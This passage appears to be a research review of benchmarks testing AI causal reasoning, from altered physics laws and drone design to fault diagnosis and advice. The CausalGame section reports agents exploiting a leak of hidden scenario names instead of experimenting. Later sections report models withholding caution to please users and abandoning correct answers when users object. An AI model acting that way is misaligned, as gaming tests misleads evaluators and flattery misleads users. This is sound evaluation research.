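*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the laws of physics so that models can't rely on remembered ones. In one kind of change, a force that normally weakens with the square of distance weakens with the cube instead. Doubling the distance then cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter, which an agent can discover by measuring the force at both distances. The benchmark has 108 altered laws from 12 areas of physics.

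Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the easiest, the agent sets the inputs and sees the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system. For example, the agent might see only how an object moves and have to infer the force from that motion, using other equations given in the task. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right structure, even if its constants are wrong.

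| Model | Easy law, seen directly | Hard law, seen directly | Hard law in a complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| o4-mini | 88.9% | 52.8% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2% | 36.8% | 2.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

These are good results for GPT-5, which could not have looked the laws up. But performance fell quickly as the systems got more complicated, and small amounts of noise in the measurements also sharply reduced accuracy. A tool for running code helped the weaker models, raising GPT-4.1's overall score to 18.9%, but slightly lowered the scores of some stronger ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute that drop to agents fitting a formula before they had explored enough.

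NewtonBench leaves out part of what makes real causes hard to find. The agent knows which inputs exist, can set each one, and receives the equations for the rest of the system. A doctor or an engineer usually has to consider far more possible causes and work from misleading records.

### Experiments with misleading records

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes misleading records. An agent designs drones by deciding how strongly to protect seven parts, including the engine, the wings and the antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to 10 batches before submitting a final design, which the simulator tests on a fleet of 1,000. The researchers point out that neither NewtonBench nor BoxingGym, another suite in which agents design experiments, includes selection bias or hidden confounders.

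In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Bad weather destroys some antennas, and the drones that lose them are more likely to return. The agent sees damage only on the drones that return, many of which have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna gets more drones shot down because it keeps the signal on, even though the visible damage makes it look like the obvious remedy. The agent can discover this effect by sending out batches with strong and weak antennas and comparing how many come back.

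Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did best of the 30 models, with 68.0% of its drones surviving on average. Leaving the original design unchanged achieves 49.0%, and the best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario, so Claude Opus 4.5 gained 19 points out of a possible 29 to 36. Choosing a design at random scored 52.0%. Having a language model analyse ten random batches scored 57.5%, better than some of the agents that chose their own experiments. When the researchers removed the selection bias, the average agent's survival rate rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

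Agents also had to explain their designs. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, and even good designs often came with the wrong explanation. The language models that graded the reports agreed only moderately on this part, so the exact share is uncertain. The designs also suggest weak causal reasoning. In about one in ten sessions with the antenna scenarios, the agent found a good setting and then moved away from it. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced antenna protection to 5, within the best range, and 70% of its drones survived. It then raised the protection again and submitted a design with 10.

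Some agents avoided experimenting altogether by using the names of the hidden scenarios, which the simulator's interface accidentally revealed. These agents gained 18.5 points on average. The researchers fixed the leak before collecting their main results. Tests of this kind need checking for such leaks, just as written tests need checking for contamination.

### Repairing a failing system

The most thorough of these tests is ACED (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026. In its main part, ACED-Repair, an agent has 15 experiments to find out why the output of a production system has dropped and recommend a fix. The system might be a greenhouse, a hospital ward or a data centre. It has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, and a hidden structural causal model determines the outcome of every experiment.

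On each turn, the agent can do one of four things:

- Measure 400 units, such as greenhouse plots, as they currently run.
- Set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400 units and observe the result.
- Run code on the data collected so far.
- Submit a final answer.

The names and numbers are realistic, but the benchmark assigns each control's causal role at random. Irrigation may cause the trouble in one world and do nothing in another, so an agent cannot rely on what it has read about greenhouses.

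In one greenhouse, the irrigation system delivers 12.1 pulses of water a day, far below the best setting of 25.6. This makes a micronutrient unavailable to the plants, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. The agent cannot see the nutrient problem, but it can measure dead leaf tissue, a reliable sign of it. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also vary with yield, but only because of when the plots were planted. Three treatments reduce the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three other controls do harm at high doses.

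An agent that studied only the first measurements might conclude that temperature or moisture was the cause. A better approach would be to change only the irrigation, see that yield rises, and try higher settings until it stops rising. At 25.6 pulses, a typical plot yields about 1,040 grams per square metre per week, up from about 690.

ACED scores a fix by how much of the best possible gain it achieves:

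benefit = (result with the fix − result with no change) / (best possible result − result with no change).

A fix passes if this value is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, the yield would have to reach roughly 690 + 0.9 × 350 = 1,005 grams. Increasing irrigation by too little would therefore fail, even though it would raise the yield.

The agent also has to give a causal account. It must name a signal that marks the hidden cause, list the misleading signals, and say whether raising each true lever (a control that acts on the cause) helps or harms. The account's score is the average of these parts and must be at least 0.8. Irrigation is the only true lever in the greenhouse, so the account there has three parts. An agent whose only mistake was leaving out one of the two misleading signals would score (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 and pass, while one whose only mistake was naming the wrong signal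 for the hidden cause would score 0.67 and fail. ACED accepts a world only if both the fix and the account pass.

### How the agents did

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 43% of worlds accepted, averaged over three runs of 54 worlds. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. Single runs are unreliable. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs on the same worlds.

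Each world has one of nine causal structures. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which the recommended fix passed, whether or not the account did:

| The difficulty | What a working fix requires | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | Change the setting further upstream | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| The records leave out some units | Compare interventions, not records | 58 | 56 | 50 |
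| The records suggest the wrong direction | Move the control the other way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | Find that setting and its dose | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| A control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | Ignore that control | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Both too little and too much do harm | Find the dose in between | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Two controls work mainly together | Combine them | 3 | 61 | 50 |
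| Two independent causes | Fix both | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treat the right subgroup and fix a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5's figures come from 60 worlds of each type. The other two models' figures come from six worlds of each type, each run three times, so GPT-6 Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts. When a world had two independent causes, agents rarely recommended fixes for both. In three worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly which subgroup to treat but left out the fix for the other cause.

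The simulator can grade every combination an agent tried, so Chen and colleagues could trace where investigations stopped. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a true lever in isolation in 94% of worlds and in the helpful direction in 89%, but tried a working fix in only 50%. Where it didn't try one, it was usually missing the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed at an earlier step, testing a true lever in isolation in 59% of worlds. Across all models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account.

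The second part of the benchmark, ACED-Query, shows that much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to investigate. Its simplest questions name the variables and ask, for example, whether one affects another. The agent can still request data and run interventions, but it knows what to compare. Nine of 17 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored at least 96% on these questions with at least one agent design. In ACED-Repair, Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 2% of worlds accepted.

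Some failures came from poor record-keeping. In the standard set-up, the agent sees only its latest result and the notes it wrote on the previous turn, though it can reanalyse stored data with code. Showing agents their whole history raised GPT-6 Astra's acceptance from 41% in its first run to 56%, and the small open model Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 found working fixes in 52% of worlds instead of 39%, but its acceptance barely changed. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance did not change. Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance from 17% to 30%. A low score can therefore reflect how much of its history an agent could see and how many experiments it could run, as well as its reasoning.

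### What a simple procedure can do

A short script with no language model found fixes almost as often as the best agent. The script measures the system once and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the one or two that work. On a smaller set of worlds, with the same 15 experiments, the script fixed 51%, GPT-6 Astra fixed 53%, and picking controls and doses at random fixed 13%. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script fixed 52.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%.

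The script had some advantages, since it kept all its data in memory and its programmers knew what kind of problem it would face. But when GPT-6 Astra had its full history, it fixed 65% of the worlds in a single run, compared with the script's 51%. The script's causal accounts were also poor, and it never fixed a world with two independent causes or a treatment that helps only one subgroup.

Even so, the comparison with the script changes how to interpret a 50% fix rate. The script succeeds by testing its guesses, so its fixes rest on interventions, but it follows the same few steps every time. An agent that matches it may have learned only to "try whatever correlates most". Success where the script fails, or a correct explanation of why the fix works, would be better evidence of causal reasoning.

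Chen and colleagues describe several limits. The worlds are synthetic and leave out changes over time and measurement error. Agents choose from a fixed list of controls, whereas scientists often have to invent an experiment. The trace shows where an investigation stopped, but not whether it stopped because of poor causal reasoning, poor statistics or a poor search. The researchers also warn that success on the benchmark doesn't prove an agent is ready for real scientific or policy work. Because the roles are random, the benchmark may also underestimate how well an agent would do in a real greenhouse, where its knowledge of plants would help.

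### What this means for 2025

Three of the studies had appeared by 31 December 2025, with mixed results. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explored the blicket machine badly, and the laboratory agents ignored their results. But GPT-5 recovered three quarters of NewtonBench's altered laws by experiment. This was the best evidence available for the strong reading, although GPT-5 failed on most of the hard laws in complex systems.

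The blicket results for GPT-5 strengthen the case, because the dating rule also counts later tests of models that customers could use in 2025. They show that a commercial model of that year could find causes by experiment in a small system with clear results. CausalGame is evidence against the claim that such models could do so reliably with misleading records. It tested 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two of the leading models at the end of the year, and all of them fell well short of the best possible designs.

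ACED-Repair tested only two models from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Neither had any worlds accepted, but both were open-weight models well behind the leaders. The evidence about the leaders is indirect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out a few months after Gemini 3 Pro, had only one of 54 worlds accepted, so its predecessor probably would not have done much better. If GPT-6 Astra almost never repaired a system with two independent causes in 2026, the models of 2025 probably could not either. Its successes with single causes are little evidence of what models could do in 2025.

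## Checking performance on real failures, real trials and everyday advice

Outside constructed tests, the true cause is often disputed or unknown, so there are fewer good records of how AI systems perform. The most useful cover faults in business software, the results of randomised experiments, medical diagnosis and chatbot advice.

### Faults in business software

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of fault-finding, the task for which companies such as IBM and Dynatrace sell causal AI products. It contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68 GB of monitoring data. The data include event logs, measurements such as memory use, and traces showing how each request passed from one service to another. A typical question gives a half-hour period and asks for one or more of three facts: which component failed first, when it failed and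 why.

An answer earns a point only if every requested fact is correct, although the time can be off by a minute. The prompt lists all the possible components and reasons. If every combination of facts is equally common, random guessing would score roughly 4%.

The best score in the paper was 11.3%, or 38 of the 335 failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved it as a pair of agents, one to plan the investigation and one to write and run code. When the model read a sample of the data directly, it scored 5.4%, even though engineers had picked out the most useful measurements. In September 2025, 11.3% was still the top score on the official leaderboard, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025).

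*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in the same two-agent system. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists a much higher score for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2025 | 6.9% |
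| Solar Pro 2 | 2025 | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 34.9% |

Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify the mistakes in all 1,675 runs and checked its classifications themselves. In 71% of runs, the agent misread the data, for example by giving a plausible explanation that the numbers did not support. In 64%, it left out relevant components or measurements, for example by checking processor use but never the network. In 40%, it treated a symptom as the cause, usually by blaming the first abnormal thing it found. This last mistake is clearly a failure of causal reasoning, but some others, such as coding errors, are not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that failed in 66% of its runs, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 scored no better than guessing.

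All five models often made the same mistakes, which the researchers blame on the two-agent design. But all five used that design, so the comparison can't separate a fault in the design from a weakness that the models share. Changing the design is a better test. When the two agents could see each other's code and full results, GPT-5 mini's correct answers on a set of bank failures rose from none to two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from one to three. Each set seems to have had 41 failures, so these gains are too small to show which explanation is right. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* that complicated agent systems make it hard to tell whether poor reasoning or poor design caused a failure.

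The answer key is also disputed. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* says the faults were injected deliberately and argues that the data do not always reveal them. In one case the answer is high memory use in a database, but memory use was about 98% before, during and after the fault. In another, 13 components behaved abnormally, and the one labelled as the cause was among the less suspicious. Traversal sells a competing approach, so it stands to benefit from the criticism. Xu and colleagues had three engineers check the labels and remove failures that the data could not explain. If Traversal is right about these cases, the best answer would be that the data are not enough to identify the cause, but that answer would score zero.

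A correct answer can also come from poor reasoning. OpenRCA checks the cause but not the path from the cause to the symptoms. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *OpenRCA 2.0* that this reduces the task largely to matching patterns. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a similar test, describes three investigations in which an agent named the right component and cause but got no credit for collecting evidence. Overall scores also hide differences between systems, as Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) discuss in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the five models Kim and colleagues tested, but it solved six of the 51 telecom failures, while GPT-5 mini solved eight.

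Two newer tests give similar results. In *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), agents diagnose failures from logs and dependencies. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47%, GPT-5.5 about 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, used a working online shop with 19 services. The best of five leading models found every root cause in 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents and scored only 10% on the hardest tasks, which began with vague reports such as "users are reporting site issues". Again, the agents often blamed the most visible symptom.

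No vendor of causal fault-finding software appears to have published its product's score on a test that its competitors can also take. A vendor's trial on a system and faults of its own choosing doesn't provide such a score. IBM helped create ITBench-AA, but the scores above are for general language models, not for IBM's product Instana. Traversal created ORCA-Bench with Columbia University and Cornell Tech, but its summary of the results doesn't include a score for its own product.

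For the forecast, these results are mainly relevant to the middle reading, because the agents had to interpret unfamiliar data but could not run experiments on the systems. Several models from 2025 did poorly at this in one set-up, but the results do not include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The jump to 34.9% early in 2026 makes it risky to assume that those models would have scored near 10%.

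### Comparing an estimate with a randomised trial

The strongest check on an estimated effect is a randomised trial of the same intervention in the same population. An analyst or AI system estimates the effect from ordinary records without seeing the trial's result. Because the trial does not rely on assumptions about confounders, a large disagreement between the two results usually means the assumptions behind the estimate were wrong.

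The economist Robert LaLonde made the classic comparison in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). In the 1970s, an American programme gave temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work, and a lottery decided which applicants got a place. LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, as an analyst without a trial would have to. In a much-used subset of the men, which Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba selected in 1999, the 185 participants earned an average of $1,532 in 1975, before the programme, and $6,349 in 1978, after it.

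| Comparison group | Earnings in 1975 | Earnings in 1978 | Effect from 1978 earnings alone | Effect from difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's control group | $1,267 | $4,555 | +$1,794 | +$1,529 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | $19,063 | $21,554 | −$15,205 | +$2,326 |
| Current Population Survey | $13,651 | $14,847 | −$8,498 | +$3,621 |

According to the trial, the programme raised earnings by about $1,800 a year. Comparing participants with the men in the surveys makes the programme look very harmful, because most of those men already had steady jobs. Difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's earnings grew, correctly finds a positive effect. But its estimate is about 30% above the trial's main estimate with one survey, and about twice the trial's with the other. Without the trial, no one could have told from these figures which survey to trust.

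LaLonde found that many standard methods failed to reproduce the trial's result. Dehejia and Wahba came within a few hundred dollars of it by comparing participants only with surveyed men who resembled them. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later showed that this success depended heavily on which participants the analysis included.

A tester could give an AI system the participants' records and a survey, ask for the programme's effect and compare the answer with the trial's estimate. LaLonde's own data are too well known for this. A recent trial with unpublished results would be better, and ideally there would be several, because one close match could be luck. The comparison also has to allow for uncertainty in the trial's estimate. In LaLonde's data, that estimate has a standard error of about $650, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $500 to $3,100, and an answer of $2,326 is compatible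 with it.

Most of the data-analysis tests described earlier compare a model's answers with a published analysis or a simulation. A model that agrees with a published analysis has done what an expert did, but the expert may have been wrong, and a trial can test that.

### Predicting experiments

Language models have also predicted the results of experiments without analysing any data. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and more than 100,000 participants. In such an experiment, some participants might read an argument for a policy before all of them give their opinion of it. The researchers described the materials to GPT-4 and had it simulate the answers of people with different backgrounds. The correlation between predicted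 and actual effects was 0.85, and it was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

Those figures are impressive because each effect is the result of an intervention and the model could not have memorized the unpublished ones. But correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the real effects, not whether they are the right size. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 are perfectly correlated with them, even though each is double the true effect. GPT-4's predictions tended to be too large.

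Correct predictions may also rest on causal knowledge the model already has. A model that has read thousands of arguments about taxes can predict, even in a new experiment, that people will like a policy less after reading that it will raise their taxes. Applying old knowledge to a new message still takes some generalisation, so the model is doing more than recalling a finding. Stronger evidence of causal reasoning would come from experiments whose results surprised most forecasters, or from a model that could work out the result from a newly described mechanism.

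A 2024 study suggests that familiarity with a field can help models predict its results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed models and human experts two versions of a research summary, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. The models picked the real version 81% of the time, and the experts 63%. Models with only seven billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, although models of that size and period were generally weak at multi-step reasoning. The models scored each version by how predictable its wording was, which requires a good sense of what neuroscientists usually find but no explicit causal argument.

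### Diagnosing patients step by step

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Harsha Nori, Mayank Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, appeared in *Science* in 2026. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The diagnostician starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to name the disease. A second language model has the case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for.

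In the June 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 79% of cases correctly while spending an average of $7,850 on simulated tests. Microsoft's system had a model play a panel of doctors, including one who challenged the leading diagnosis and one who watched costs. With o3, this system diagnosed 80% of cases correctly at about $2,400 each. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged 20%, but they could not consult colleagues, search engines or reference works as they normally would.

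The study tests whether a model can decide what evidence to collect, which the strong reading also requires. But ordering a blood test is an observation, not an intervention, because it reveals something about the patient without changing anything. The final judgement is about association, because it is how probable each disease is given the findings. Knowing which diseases produce which symptoms is causal knowledge, and o3 clearly had a lot of it. Answering a question about treatment would require more. For instance, fever is a sign of infection, but correctly diagnosing the infection doesn't establish whether lowering the fever would shorten the illness.

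### Giving business advice

People who want advice seldom ask whether a correlation might be misleading. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether language models raise the problem without being asked. Each of six scenarios described a correlation that could not establish a cause. In one, the time employees spent writing reports fell by 40% after a firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time.

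Okumura gave the model each scenario with two different prompts, 10 times per prompt. One prompt asked it to examine the data academically from the perspective of causal relationships. The other asked what management should do. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group. In a second experiment, Okumura collected new business advice and then asked the model to reconsider it from the causal perspective.

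| Model | Cautious when asked about causes | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after being asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

Nearly all the cautious advice came in the report-writing scenario, where the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only one of 200 responses was cautious. The models could therefore recognise the problem but rarely mentioned it when the user seemed to have decided already.

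Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful suppresses their caution. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from others, because the academic prompt both set a scholarly tone and told the model to think about causes. That instruction alone might have made the models more cautious, just as hints raised scores on CausalPitfalls, the test of common statistical mistakes. All the prompts were in Japanese and about businesses adopting AI, and one of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.7, graded the responses. Okumura checked its grades on 50 responses, all of them Claude's own advice, and agreed with 45. The four models date from 2026, so the study is only indirect evidence about 2025.

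### Holding to an answer under pressure

Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) included models from 2025 in *CausalT5k*. They wrote 5,147 short cases, some with sound causal evidence and some with a trap such as confounding or selection bias. For 304 of the cases, they recorded the model's answer and then had the user disagree.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after pressure | Correct answers abandoned |
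|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 at first but far lower after the user objected. GPT-3.5 improved because it corrected all its wrong answers under pressure and gave up only about a fifth of its right ones. The final score depends partly on how many mistakes the model had to correct, so the share of correct answers abandoned is a better measure of firmness. Anyone judging the forecast can use the first column to see what a model can work out and the last to see how far a user who disagrees can rely on it.

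A model can also name a flaw and then give an answer that ignores it. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball get better scores, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model might mention the golfers' experience and still conclude that the ball improves their scores. Across 1,000 cases, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the flaw 77% to 91% of the time. But in 48% to 55% of all cases, they named the flaw and still gave an answer inconsistent with it.

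Models can also fail by rejecting sound claims. On a separate set of 100 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both rejected every unsound claim, but Claude also rejected 40% of the sound ones and GPT-5.2 rejected 10%. Both models would have scored 100% on a test that contained only unsound claims.

### Summarising research

Many users read causal claims in a chatbot's summary of a scientific paper, and the paper may overstate its evidence. For the University of Pennsylvania paper *Narrative License*, a team led by Calvin Isch and Timothy Dörr used language models to analyse 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data. Such data describe people or groups at a single point in time and rarely establish causes. An average of 46% of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract, and the share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. In experiments, the team also found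 that people were more likely to believe a finding was causal if the abstract described it that way.

When asked to simplify a study or explain its practical implications, language models often make a correlation sound more causal than the evidence justifies, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*. Some other prompts produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the original abstracts. The article adds that summaries can shift with the user's beliefs, so two people may get different accounts of the same paper.

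## Setting the pass mark

Whether a score counts as "advanced" depends on what the system has to beat. GPT-5.2 scored 91.7% on CLadder, the test of formal causal questions, which is enough for some standards and not for others:

| Standard | Score on CLadder | Does 91.7% reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | Yes |
| A simple program | 87% | Yes |
| Ordinary people | None, as the questions need college-level statistics | – |
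| Trained graduate students | 94.8% | Unclear |
| The correct answer every time | 100% | No |

The fourth result is unclear because the students answered only 100 questions. The 95% interval for their score runs from about 89% to 98%, which includes GPT-5.2's score.

Chance is easy to calculate but too low a pass mark, because a system can beat it with a shortcut. A better minimum is the score of a program that ignores causes. Clarke and colleagues propose using results like the 87% from their random forest, which they trained on surface features. Chen and colleagues provide a similar minimum for experiments with a script that tests whichever controls correlate most with output. Conventional causal-discovery software does infer causes, so a language model that only equals it on Corr2Cause may still be reasoning well.

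### Where people go wrong

Comparing a system with ordinary people fits the everyday idea of reasoning "like a human". *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with a task that needs no training in statistics. The human answers came from 48 undergraduates in a 2017 study by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann.

Each student read a story in which two causes have the same effect. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students then used information about some of these factors to rate how likely another was, from 0 to 100. The models answered the same 11 types of question.

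The story gives no probabilities, but its structure, a collider, still constrains the answers. Suppose that each cause is present in half of all societies, independently of the other, and that mobility is high exactly when at least one cause is present. The correct answers are then:

| What is known | Chance of high urbanisation |
|---|---|
| Interest in religion is low | 50% |
| Mobility is high | 67% |
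| Mobility is high and interest in religion is low | 50% |
| Mobility is high and interest in religion is normal | 100% |

The drop from 67% to 50% is called explaining away. Low interest in religion already accounts for the high mobility, so there is less reason to suspect urbanisation.

The students departed from this pattern in two ways. They rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. They also showed only weak explaining away.

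The researchers measured how closely each model's answers matched the students' and how well a causal model of the story could reproduce them. Both measures are correlations, so 1 is a perfect match:

| | Similarity to students | Fit to a causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Students | – | 0.77 |

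Claude's answers were closer to the students' than GPT-4o's were, but GPT-4o followed the causal rules more closely. A model that matched the students exactly would be "as good as people" but would follow those rules less closely than three of these four models. None of the four got explaining away entirely right. Claude and GPT-3.5 rated one cause as more likely, not less, after learning that the other was present.

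In the master's thesis *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, Dettki (2025) put the same questions to more than 20 models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Most treated the two causes as independent and showed stronger explaining away than the students. Replacing the real-world terms with random strings made little difference. Adding irrelevant sentences made the answers less consistent, but asking the models to think step by step restored much of the consistency. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a workshop paper from the same project, reports that 24 of 30 models and settings exceeded the students' level of explaining away.

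By late 2025, commercial models had beaten undergraduates at following the rules of a small, fully described causal graph. This supports only the weak reading of the forecast, and only for one type of graph.

It is also less clear than it seems that the students' weak explaining away was a mistake. Suppose that many things the story leaves out also produce mobility, so that it is high in 50% of societies with neither cause, 75% of those with one and 87.5% of those with both. The correct answers in the last two rows of the first table about urbanisation become

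interest in religion is low: 0.875 / (0.875 + 0.75) = 54%

interest in religion is normal: 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60%.

The gap shrinks from 50 points to six. The students' gap was about 10 points, so their answers would make sense if there were many unmentioned causes. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, conclude that people seem to allow for such causes, while most models rely more strictly on the ones in the story. The prompts didn't specify which to do. A manager who asks why sales fell would probably want an answer that allows for causes nobody has listed. But extra causes of mobility would not excuse the students' other error, because such causes do not link urbanisation to religion.

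Human performance also depends on the set-up. Adults did well in the blicket games run by Samiei and colleagues, who point out that people did worse in earlier studies where they saw only evidence that someone else had chosen. Anyone who claims that a system "beats humans" should therefore say which humans and what they were allowed to do.

### Why trained analysts are a moving target

Trained analysts are a better benchmark for "advanced" reasoning, since an advanced skill is one that most people lack. But they are expensive to recruit and often disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites a study in which 73 research teams produced widely varying estimates for the same question about immigration. In the paper's own tests, language-model agents analyzing the same data also frequently reached opposite conclusions in separate runs about whether a hypothesis was supported.

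*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 agents analyse trends in the same New York Stock Exchange data. For one measure, the choice between absolute and signed values moved the median estimate from a rise of 1.6% a year to a fall of 0.6%. All 150 agents fitted the same kind of trend line, and none tried the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had used. The study was about trends rather than causes, but it shows that a large group of agents can't stand in for a panel of people. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that agents' estimates were mostly close to the range of human teams' estimates, except for one outcome that combined several survey items.

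If experts disagree this much, a tester should compare a system with several analysts rather than one published estimate. The analysts should also have their normal tools. The doctors in Microsoft's diagnosis study worked without colleagues or reference works and averaged 20% accuracy, which is too low to serve as an expert standard.

The correct answer is the only standard that doesn't depend on who took the test. It works better for marking answers than for setting the pass mark, because requiring 100% would fail every human expert. It also applies only when the question has a single correct answer, which can be "cannot tell".

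A reasonable rule for "advanced" combines three of the standards. Testers mark each response against the correct answer. The whole 95% interval for the system's score must lie above the score of the best simple program that ignores causes. The system must also do at least as well as trained analysts who answer the same questions with their normal tools. Beating ordinary people would justify a weaker word, such as "competent".

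### How many successes are enough

Suppose that a vendor announces that its fault-finding product identified the root cause in 27 of 30 incidents. The score is 90%, but 30 incidents are only a sample of those the product will face. One standard method for estimating the range of plausible true rates is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed score, n is the number of incidents, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 30, this becomes

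(0.964 ± 0.125) / 1.128,

or about 74% to 97%. A product that is right only 74% of the time would get 27 or more out of 30 about 3% of the time, so luck of this kind is unusual but possible.

The interval assumes that the incidents are independent. If six came from each of five customers, some would probably resemble each other. A common correction divides the number of incidents by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per customer and ρ is the correlation between results at the same customer. With ρ = 0.2, the 30 incidents carry as much information as 15 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 66% to 98%.

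To show that the product is at least 90% reliable, the vendor has to make a lower rate implausible. A product that is right exactly 90% of the time would get 28 incidents in a row right with a probability of

0.9²⁸ = 0.052,

and 29 in a row with a probability of

0.9²⁹ = 0.047.

The product therefore needs 29 straight successes to bring the probability below the usual limit of 5%. The vendor needs 46 incidents if the product makes one mistake, and 76 if it makes three.

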